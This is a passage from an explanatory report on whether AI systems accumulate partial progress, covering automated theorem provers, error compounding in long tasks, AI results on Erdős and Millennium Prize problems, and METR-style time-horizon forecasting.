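Independent attempts beat AlphaEvolve's published bound, but they used a different model, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better. They also beat OpenEvolve with the same model and the same number of attempts, but OpenEvolve's prompts were so long that the model often ran out of context before finishing its answer.

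Even independent attempts on this problem made some cumulative progress. In each attempt, the model wrote a program that could run for up to ten minutes and typically improved a mathematical object in small steps. Each attempt was therefore a guess at a search procedure, which kept its own partial results as it ran.

On a related problem about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, TTT-Discover lowered the bound in stages. It first reached about 1.510 by trying and refining methods that follow the slope of the score. It then reached about 1.504 with linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. Finally, it concentrated on the constraints that were nearly binding and reached 1.50287, a new record. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they never intervened, whereas people had suggested some of the ideas in AlphaEvolve's work on the same problem.

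TTT-Discover didn't always win. It fell short of AlphaEvolve on a second problem about overlaps and only matched the best known results on packing circles into a square. In another competition to program graphics chips, its code was no faster than the best human entry.

The researchers trained the model to find one solution and didn't aim to make it better at other problems, so the results don't contradict Tao's remark that working on one problem leaves a model no better at related ones. Like AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover requires a graded score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call problems with pass-or-fail rewards the most important direction for future work.

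AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, got around this for proofs. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a language model generated easier problems related to the one AlphaProof had to solve, and AlphaProof then trained on them.

### Proved lemmas as stored progress

A proof checker returns only a pass or a fail, but it can do so for each part of a proof. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a model that writes Lean proofs as a series of separate lemmas, whereas an earlier style put the whole argument into one theorem with the intermediate results inside it. Separate lemmas show which results the model has proved and which are still missing, and the system can combine lemmas from different attempts.

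A small calculation shows how much this can add. Suppose a theorem needs six lemmas, and an attempt proves each of them with a probability of 50%, independently. The chance that at least one of five attempts proves all six is about 8%. If the system keeps every lemma that Lean accepts, it fails to get a given lemma only if all five attempts miss it, which happens 3% of the time. The chance that it has all six after five attempts is then

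(1 − 0.5⁵)⁶ ≈ 83%

The calculation assumes that all five attempts try to prove the same six lemmas. If each attempt divides the theorem differently, the lemmas may be correct but not fit together, so sharing a plan is as important as storing the results. Proved lemmas may also turn out to be irrelevant, so a system can prove many of them without getting closer to the theorem.

Later provers organise their work around such a store. The model in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) submits one lemma at a time to Lean, and the system caches each lemma that passes so the model does not have to write it again. The model can also search Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and run Python programs. In *OpenProver* (2026), a planning model keeps a repository of intermediate results and can have Lean check any of them, while several other models work on parts of the proof in parallel. Those other models can save Lean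 code, which the software adds to the beginning of every later check.

OpenProver usually starts with a proof in ordinary mathematical language, then translates it into Lean. If the translation reveals a flaw, it can repair the original argument. A failure in Lean therefore gives the system some information about where the proof goes wrong, which rejecting the whole proof would not.

Mathlib is a much larger store of the same kind, built up by people over years. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that Mathlib's reusable lemmas make searching the library central to any substantial automated proof. *OpenProver* says translation into Lean should get easier as the library grows. When a model adds a lemma to the library, it can make later proofs easier for any model or mathematician, even though the model's own weights stay the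 same.

### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Lean keeps false lemmas out of the store of saved results, but an ordinary conversation has no similar check. A model that works for a long time reads its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the consequences with a very simple task. They gave a model a list of common English words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

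The error rate rose as the conversation went on, though even a constant rate would have produced a decline of this kind. To find out why it rose, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured how often the model handled turn 100 correctly. They scored the change from the previous total, so a wrong total didn't by itself make the next answer wrong.

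Even with a completely correct history, small models did worse at turn 100 than at the beginning, apparently because the conversation was long, while very large models did hardly any worse. But all of these models, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters, made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because pre-training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, so a model given a text full of mistakes is likely to make more.

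Keeping a record of earlier work could hurt these models' performance as well as help it. Sinha and colleagues tested several remedies. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this is possible only when the older turns no longer matter. Asking the model to check its earlier total helped some models for a while, but the checks used up the available space and sometimes contained new mistakes. Taking a majority vote on each turn helped only slightly.

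That last result seems to conflict with Meyerson's. This is probably because Meyerson's calls included only the current position and the previous move, and the model reasoned in writing before it answered. In Sinha's test, the voters answered without reasoning, so they may often have made the same mistake.

The remedy that worked best was using models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3 models trained this way did equally well at turn 100 whatever was in their history, even if every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test of how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered directly managed six at most. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the original effect is probably a smaller obstacle than it was.

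However, when Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. They think this may be why the mistakes did no harm. If so, ignoring earlier answers wouldn't help on a task where later steps have to use them.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in records of agents that failed at more realistic tasks. They judged that repeated mistakes of this kind contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). These are rough estimates based on other people's notes on the failures, and an agent can repeat a mistake simply because it can't find a better approach.

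### Who chooses the subgoals

Tao's other complaint was that AI tools are poor at finding intermediate stages to aim for. Meyerson and colleagues didn't test this, since they supplied the strategy themselves, though they note that models suggest the same strategy most often when they aren't given one.

They also ran a small experiment in which the model split the problem itself. To multiply two large numbers, it proposed several ways of dividing the problem into two simpler ones and voted on the best. It divided the parts the same way, up to a fixed depth, then voted on how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Models can therefore choose workable subgoals, at least in a subject whose textbooks contain many examples of them.

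Choosing the order of subgoals is harder for some models. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested six models that picked an agent's next action in ALFWorld. In some tasks, the agent has to put away two objects, in either order. In others, it has to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it in its place, so the two subgoals have a fixed order. The best model completed 83% of the two-object tasks and 41% of the fixed-order tasks, and the weakest completed 38% and 9%. The models tended to go for the easier subgoal when the other one had to come first.

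The comparison is imperfect because heating an object also requires finding a microwave and using it properly, which may make those tasks harder for other reasons. Each model also tried each task only once. Still, this is a failure to identify the right intermediate stage on tasks that a child could plan.

Other systems have the model write a plan before it acts. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), the model reads the task and lists its subgoals in the order they have to happen. It does this once, without comparing alternative plans or revising the list later. It also gets one worked example of a plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) gives its planning model more help, including a list of typical phases for a household task, such as finding the object and applying any heating or cleaning. The model has to adapt these phases to the task, put them in order and decide which to divide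 further. In both cases, the subgoals come partly from the model and partly from a person.

Theorem provers get less help of this kind. The models themselves produce Seed-Prover's lemmas and OpenProver's intermediate results, so nobody has to list them beforehand. A bad choice of lemma wastes some computing but does no lasting damage, because Lean rejects false statements and the system can try another. So the models only need to choose well often enough that some of their intermediate results pass the checker and can be kept. It is less clear whether they can choose the lemmas that matter for a deep theorem.

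AlphaEvolve needs no subgoals, but someone, usually the user, has to design the score (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). For some mathematical problems the score is obvious, such as the size of the largest object that meets a condition, but for others designing it takes a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering unstated constraints and working out which rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only by seeing what the system did with their first request.

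## Open mathematics problems as a test of the two accounts

Most of the tasks described so far had a known solution, a graded score or a list of stages. Open mathematics problems, which Tao was talking about, usually have none of these, so they are a hard test of whether AI systems can build on partial progress. The evidence is uneven because companies and hobbyists usually announce only the problems their systems solve. The most useful studies are the few that fixed a list of problems beforehand and reported every result.

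### Searches through the Erdős problems

On 31 October 2025, the Erdős problems website marked 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Some of those 685 already had solutions. Erdős's questions are scattered across many sources, and mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that were already solved.

In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search through 700 conjectures that the website marked as open. Its system solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The four new solutions are 0.6% of the 700 conjectures, and all 13 are 1.9%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading the 1.9% as a success rate for proofs, because it includes the nine existing solutions and nobody had checked that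 all 700 conjectures were really open.

In May, another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) examined the nine results in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the Erdős problems website. The 353 were formal statements, and some were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes came from seven problems. The agent had clearly settled four of these, and whether it had settled a fifth depended on what "density" meant in the question. The other two remain open because the agent had settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

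These results roughly match an estimate Tao made in January. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he thought the tools of the time could solve 1 to 2% of the open problems with minimal human help. He also warned that a problem could stay open for fifty years only because nobody had seriously tried it. Several early successes were easier still. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On Christmas morning in 2025, a student posted an AI proof of problem 333 and learned within hours that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

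So Tao was right in March that AI systems were mostly solving the easier problems. It is less clear how they solved them. Liam Price, a hobbyist who helped solve several of the problems, would ask a chatbot for a solution, give it to a fresh session to check, and repeat this until the proof seemed to work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes how DeepMind's agent Aletheia, which solved the four problems in the January search, also generates, checks and revises a proof. Both processes carry a draft from one step to the next instead of starting over each time, and repairing a draft is a modest kind of partial progress.

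Some failures may also have had little to do with ability. Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, held a view close to Tao's when he spoke to Epoch AI. He put the open problems AI had solved by then at about the level of middling or easy Olympiad questions. He expected a model with more time to be "just trying more and more things" rather than having better and better ideas. He was less sure that people work differently. He said a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together, and that time is at least one of the ingredients. At the time, no model could do a task that takes a person six months.

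### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

AI models began solving harder problems in May. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's leading journals without hesitation. On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on ten more long-standing problems. Bloom had criticised using his website to measure AI progress because so many of its problems were obscure. But he and Adamczewski called the solutions to three famous ones, including the unit distance problem, a watershed.

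However the model reached the unit distance result, other people could build on it. Within weeks, mathematicians had improved on it substantially, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture.

The benchmark FrontierMath Erdős counts failures as well as successes. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August, selecting those he considered the most interesting and difficult. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, to prove or disprove it in Lean. It can run programs, delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes, and search an offline collection of 476,000 papers.

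Five models tried all 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third problem, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the run cost $405, which was over the spending limit. The run exceeded the limit because the software calculated its cost using another model's lower prices.

They then gave Astra more attempts at the same problems, often with larger budgets and different settings. The results of these attempts don't count towards the benchmark score.

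| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – | – |

This looks a good deal like Tao's picture. Astra solved two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others. If each of the 172 failed attempts had a 2% chance of success, the probability of all of them failing would be only about 3%, so the average chance was probably below 2%. Astra solved three problems on some attempts but not others, and Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 in total to reach the five solutions, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

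But an attempt here is a long session in which the agent can keep and reuse its work, and the table doesn't show what happened during it. The ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 took 11.5 hours on average, and the quickest took about five. With that average, an agent searching blindly, with the same chance of success every hour, would find about a third of its solutions in the first five hours, and the chance that none of the ten would arrive that early is only 1 or 2%. This suggests that the agent had to do a certain amount of work before it could succeed. However, part of that work was writing the proof in Lean, which takes time even after the mathematics is finished, so the delay isn't good evidence that the idea itself came in stages.

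Successful attempts at the same problem didn't always use the same argument. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom thought there were three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

Measured by published records, Astra made no partial progress on Problem 1 before solving it in a single session. The problem concerns sets of n different whole numbers in which no two groups have the same sum. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ give a fraction of one half, and the best sets mathematicians had found lowered it to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes.

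The benchmark can't detect partial progress, because it accepts only a complete proof or disproof. If a model showed that one of the conjectures would imply a famous open problem, mathematicians would value the result, but the model would score zero. It would also score zero if it found a correct argument but couldn't finish the Lean version within the budget. The unit distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on.

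AI systems score much higher on more ordinary-sized problems. In August, Tao cited the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute ten problems they have solved but never published. Seven of the ten received an acceptable proof from at least one of four AI systems, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. All ten were known to have short proofs.

By 29 October, 17 of the benchmark's own 68 problems had also been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI that month. Bloom had fixed the list in August, so the rise can't be explained by OpenAI picking problems it could already solve. But the count includes solutions found with any number of attempts and any amount of computing, so it isn't comparable with Astra's two.

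### Eighty-eight hours on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to tell whether the thousands of agents working on the problem made separate attempts or one joint effort.

The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without bound in a finite time. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. They had been training a new model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the open prize problems. They also gave it some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The table separates what people did from what the AI system did.

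| Stage | People | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Chose the problems, and told different groups of agents to try different versions, some to prove and some to disprove | Agents read, ran code and exchanged messages within their groups |
| Euler | Included it as an easier problem | Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours |
| Change of plan | Judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems, and gave them the Euler solution | – |
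| Sharing findings | Encouraged a range of approaches, then decided to pass findings between groups | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, consolidated each group's most useful findings |
| Solution | Guided the successful group with prompts based on these findings | A group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started |
| Checking | – | GPT-6 Astra produced and verified a Lean version in another 17 hours |

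The run was clearly not a set of independent attempts, because the agents worked from an earlier result, the Euler solution, and from each other's unfinished findings. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. The Euler solution took about 50 hours, so they had it for at most 38 hours before they finished. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its system did something very like what Tao had said models can't do, which is to hold on partway up a wall and jump again from there.

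But people also helped to keep and build on partial results. Researchers chose Euler as an easier, related problem, noticed that its solution was important, and moved the agents accordingly. Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared their role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The agents produced intermediate results and Codex picked out the useful ones, but people chose the largest intermediate stage and decided when to share results. Tao's complaint that AI tools are bad at identifying intermediate stages therefore still partly holds.

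It is also unknown how much the sharing helped. OpenAI describes no comparison run in which groups worked alone or went without the Euler solution. Partway through, it replaced the model with a better-trained version, which could account for some of the success. A repeat is unlikely because of the cost, which OpenAI's executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

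Even the Euler solution may have been less of an intermediate step toward the Navier–Stokes proof than it seems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model had solved Euler by completely different means from two mathematicians who had just solved a related version of it. But the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the mathematicians', according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. So the agents may have taken little of their final argument from their own Euler proof. Its main effect could have been to persuade the researchers to commit more computing to Navier–Stokes.

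Liu's comparisons are somewhat closer to a controlled test. Danus, a system Liu helped to build, runs a group of agents that share a growing network of verified facts. GPT-5.5 Pro found no solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise independence in algebra and graphs), but Danus, using GPT-5.5, solved it in about five days. Pharos, a later version for stronger models, used GPT-6 Astra to find a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry in 20 hours. Without Pharos, Astra had failed to find one even with an expert's guidance. These cases suggest that a shared store of results helps on research problems too. But Liu selected them, and the group systems may have used far more computing than the models alone.

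### What people had already worked out

Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed most of the approach that led to the Navier–Stokes solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they construct an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them into a new solution that breaks down.

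The difficulty lay in the force that pushes the fluid. The official problem allows a force only if it is smooth, meaning that it varies without sudden jumps or kinks. Each of their layers used a smooth force, but the combined force was irregular. By 2023, the pair had proved breakdown for a version of the Euler equations with an irregular force. AI systems appear to have achieved the remaining step, which was to keep the combined force smooth. This was an impressive advance, but it built on years of work by people.

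The dispute over credit is about another part of the same route. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on it with several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August, they had a Lean-verified proof of breakdown for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and they announced it about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI's.

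OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, and it recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, some of the intermediate ideas that seem to come from the agents may have come from the pair. Either way, the rumour prompted OpenAI to start the run.

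OpenAI's proof seems to be sound. The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one settles it. OpenAI solved a version with a force, and Lean accepted a proof of about 230,000 lines. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's accompanying paper. Hansen believes the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch makes it harder to tell from the paper which of the agents' ideas led to the proof that Lean checked.

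### Hundreds of solutions in October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing claimed solutions by the same unreleased model to 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems the company had posed, or roughly 9%. The Hindustan Times (2026) reported that OpenAI published no data on which problems the agents had failed to solve and released their reasoning for only ten solutions. The 9% rate is several times higher than in the Erdős searches, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the problems were similarly difficult.

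On average, a solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models, far less than the Navier–Stokes run. This fits Patel's waterline, in which a new model quickly solves every problem up to a certain difficulty. The low average suggests that most of these solutions didn't need a large team of agents to exchange findings for days, though three hours of reasoning can still contain many steps that build on each other.

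The claims also needed more checking than OpenAI had done. At the release, 127 of the 372 problems came with Lean code. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's online repository listed 300 of 719 results as formalised within about a week, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Fourteen manuscripts needed revision within days. Liu, who helped develop a checking system called OSVerify, reports that it found mistakes in each of 11 manuscripts.

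OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on an argument and a construction from it. At least some of the agents' papers therefore built on results from other papers, as mathematicians' work does, and the mistake spread because the shared result had not been reliably checked.

The release also included partial results on famous problems. One manuscript claimed that Kakeya sets in four dimensions, which contain a line segment pointing in every direction, must have full dimension. Another claimed a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. If these results hold up, Tao's remark that AI tools either succeed or fail no longer describes what they produce, because a system that doesn't prove the Riemann hypothesis can still prove something that mathematicians would recognise as a step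 towards it.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It said its model had proved the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, less than three weeks after the claim about four dimensions. The general proof may not use the earlier one, so the order of the claims doesn't show that the model built on its earlier work. OpenAI also said the model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem. It published the AI's output for both, so experts could begin to check it.

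The last of the three claims concerns another Millennium Prize Problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound foundation. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists. Outsiders could not assess the claim because OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

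Two announcements on 20 November involved people more closely. Alpöge said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and released a short note and a Lean formalisation reportedly about 17 million lines long. The same day, he and Buckmaster posted a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any force. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had independently checked the Navier–Stokes proof, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released its numerical part. They had started the year with slow progress on related equations, then solved the Euler equations with a force before claiming this harder case. This is the cumulative pattern Tao described among human mathematicians, except that AI models did much of the work and people carried the results from one stage to the next.

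### Tao's statements since March

Tao has shifted his emphasis from what AI tools can do to what mathematicians lose when the tools succeed. In his August essay, he wrote that authors help others absorb a proof by describing their insights and false starts, whereas AI tools are "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process". In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people as they explore. He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, and that more "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" would now harm the field. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao is doing very little mathematics himself and worries about young mathematicians who may lose years of work.

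His October argument doesn't depend on his March one. Even if agents constantly make partial progress, mathematicians learn nothing from it unless somebody publishes it. If a company releases only finished proofs, its system will look like a jumping machine even if it reached those proofs through partial progress.

The record since March also does little to weaken Tao's point about forgetting between sessions. The Navier–Stokes agents shared their findings as text, in messages and prompts. OpenAI gave them a better-trained model during the run, but nothing in its account suggests that the new version had learned from their work. An agent starting on a related problem the next day would have needed someone to give it the notes.

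Most of the October problems have no public notes. OpenAI's agents failed on roughly 3,600 of them, and OpenAI did not say which ones when it released the solutions. The agents' records on those problems might contain thousands of lemmas that a mathematician could use, or only failed attempts at complete solutions.

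## What each account implies for forecasting AI progress

The two accounts imply different ways to predict when AI models will succeed at a task they now fail. If capability accumulates, scores for parts of the task should rise first, while the whole-task success rate is still close to zero. If success is all-or-nothing, partial scores don't help with the prediction, and a forecaster has to rely on model scale, the number of attempts somebody will pay for, and the record of tasks that models have already completed.

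The chained-steps rule shows how much warning forecasters could have of a capability gain. Suppose a task has twenty independent steps, an attempt ends at the first error, and each generation of models halves the error rate per step.

| Generation | Error rate per step | Steps completed before the first error, on average | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 25% | 3.0 | 0.3% |
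| 3 | 12.5% | 6.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 10.9 | 28% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 14.6 | 53% |

An evaluator who gives each model ten attempts will almost certainly see no complete success from the first two generations and has about an even chance of seeing none from the third, even though the step count has risen more than sixfold by then.

Without the step count, a forecaster can conclude from ten failures in a row only that the success rate is probably below about 26%, and it takes roughly 300 to bring that limit down to 1%. A forecaster who believes in the all-or-nothing account therefore needs many attempts, like the 100,000 per problem that Hu and colleagues allowed.

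### From 1% to 50% on a twenty-step task

If a model completes a twenty-step task 1% of the time, the chained-steps rule implies that it gets each step right about 79.4% of the time, because 0.01^(1/20) ≈ 0.794. To succeed 50% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 96.6% of the time. Its error rate per step therefore has to fall by a factor of six, from 20.6% to 3.4%. On a chart of partial credit, this looks like a modest gain of about 17 points, even though the success rate on the whole task rises from 1% to 50%.

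The result changes little if success rates differ moderately between steps. If ten steps succeed 99% of the time and the other ten 64%, the whole-task success rate is again about 1%, and cutting every error rate to a sixth raises it to 53%.

The forecast does change if one step is far harder than the rest. Suppose nineteen steps always succeed and one succeeds 1% of the time. To complete the task half the time, the model only has to cut its failure rate on the hard step from 99% to 50%. But partial credit doesn't help predict when that will happen. If the hard step comes last, the model completes 95% of the task for years without getting any closer to finishing. If it comes first, the model scores almost nothing until it can do nearly the whole task. An open problem that needs one new idea may be like this.

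Dependence between steps matters even more. If a model gets a share s of n steps right on average, its whole-task success rate can be anywhere from 1 − n(1 − s), or zero if that is negative, to s. With twenty steps and an average of 79%, the success rate is 0% if every attempt contains a few mistakes, and 79% if the model either understands the task and gets every step right or misunderstands it and gets every step wrong. Even with an average of 97%, the success rate can be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

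An agent can also get from 1% to 50% by repairing more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. If it still gets 21% of steps wrong at first but repairs five out of six of these mistakes, 3.4% of steps remain wrong. A forecaster who counted only first tries would miss the improvement.

### Estimating rare successes from milestones

Safety evaluators have a practical reason to want such forecasts, since they would like to know that a model can do something dangerous before it first does it. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed splitting a task into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent at each stage with the earlier stages already complete, measures how often it reaches the next milestone, and multiplies the results:

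P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given all earlier milestones)

The stages don't have to be independent for the product to hold, because each factor is the probability of passing a stage after passing the earlier ones. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time, so it completes the task once in 10,000 attempts. If the evaluator runs 400 attempts at the whole task, there is a 96% chance that all of them fail. If she instead runs 100 attempts at each stage, she will see about ten successes per stage, enough for a rough estimate.

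In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on tasks where they could also measure the true success rate. The milestone estimates varied less than direct counts, but they were too low for many realistic tasks. The formula counts only successes that pass through every milestone in order, and agents often find another way. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time by the expected route and 5% of the time by a shortcut, the milestone estimate is 1%, while the true success rate is 6%.

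Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method in which a human expert picks the best of several actions that the agent suggests, and the evaluator corrects the estimate for the expert's help. Højmark and colleagues found that this correction was too large, and that the method underestimated success on every task they tried, by more than the milestone method did.

In a safety test, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. But evaluators can also overestimate when they use average step counts instead of separate rates for each stage. On the 32-step network, the chained-steps rule predicted more complete successes than AISI observed. Milestones are therefore better for showing that a model is getting closer to finishing a task than for calculating when it will finish.

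### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known forecasts of AI progress don't use partial credit. They extrapolate the time horizon, a measure based on task length that the research nonprofit METR introduced. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies using task length by observing that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

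Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR has 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the result as a success or a failure. Several engineers, typically about four, attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts the task repeatedly. If p is the model's success rate on tasks that take a human t minutes, METR fits the curve

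log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The constant α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

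Steady growth in the time horizon is compatible with both accounts. Even if every task went from impossible to trivial at some threshold, the share of tasks solved could rise smoothly, just as many suddenly learned skills add up to a smooth loss curve in Michaud's theory. A forecaster can extrapolate that trend fairly well but can't use it to predict when AI will be able to do a particular task.

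*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when the same model attempted the same METR task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs. So for most tasks in the suite, a given model either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. This fits Tao's remark, though METR's pass-or-fail scores can't show how far the failed runs got.

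### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's first results. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. This is the chained-steps rule with minutes as steps. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

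S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The horizon for any other success rate p follows directly:

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

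Forecasters can also use the formula to estimate when a low success rate will rise to a given level. An agent that succeeds at a task 1% of the time needs a half-life 6.6 times as long, or 2.7 doublings, to succeed 50% of the time. That takes about 19 months if horizons double every seven months, and 11 months if they double every four. At the seven-month rate, the 99% horizon reaches a given length nearly four years after the 50% horizon does.

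Ord plotted his curve against METR's data for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fit about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He also took the fit as a hint that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes, since one failed subtask seemed to make the whole task fail.

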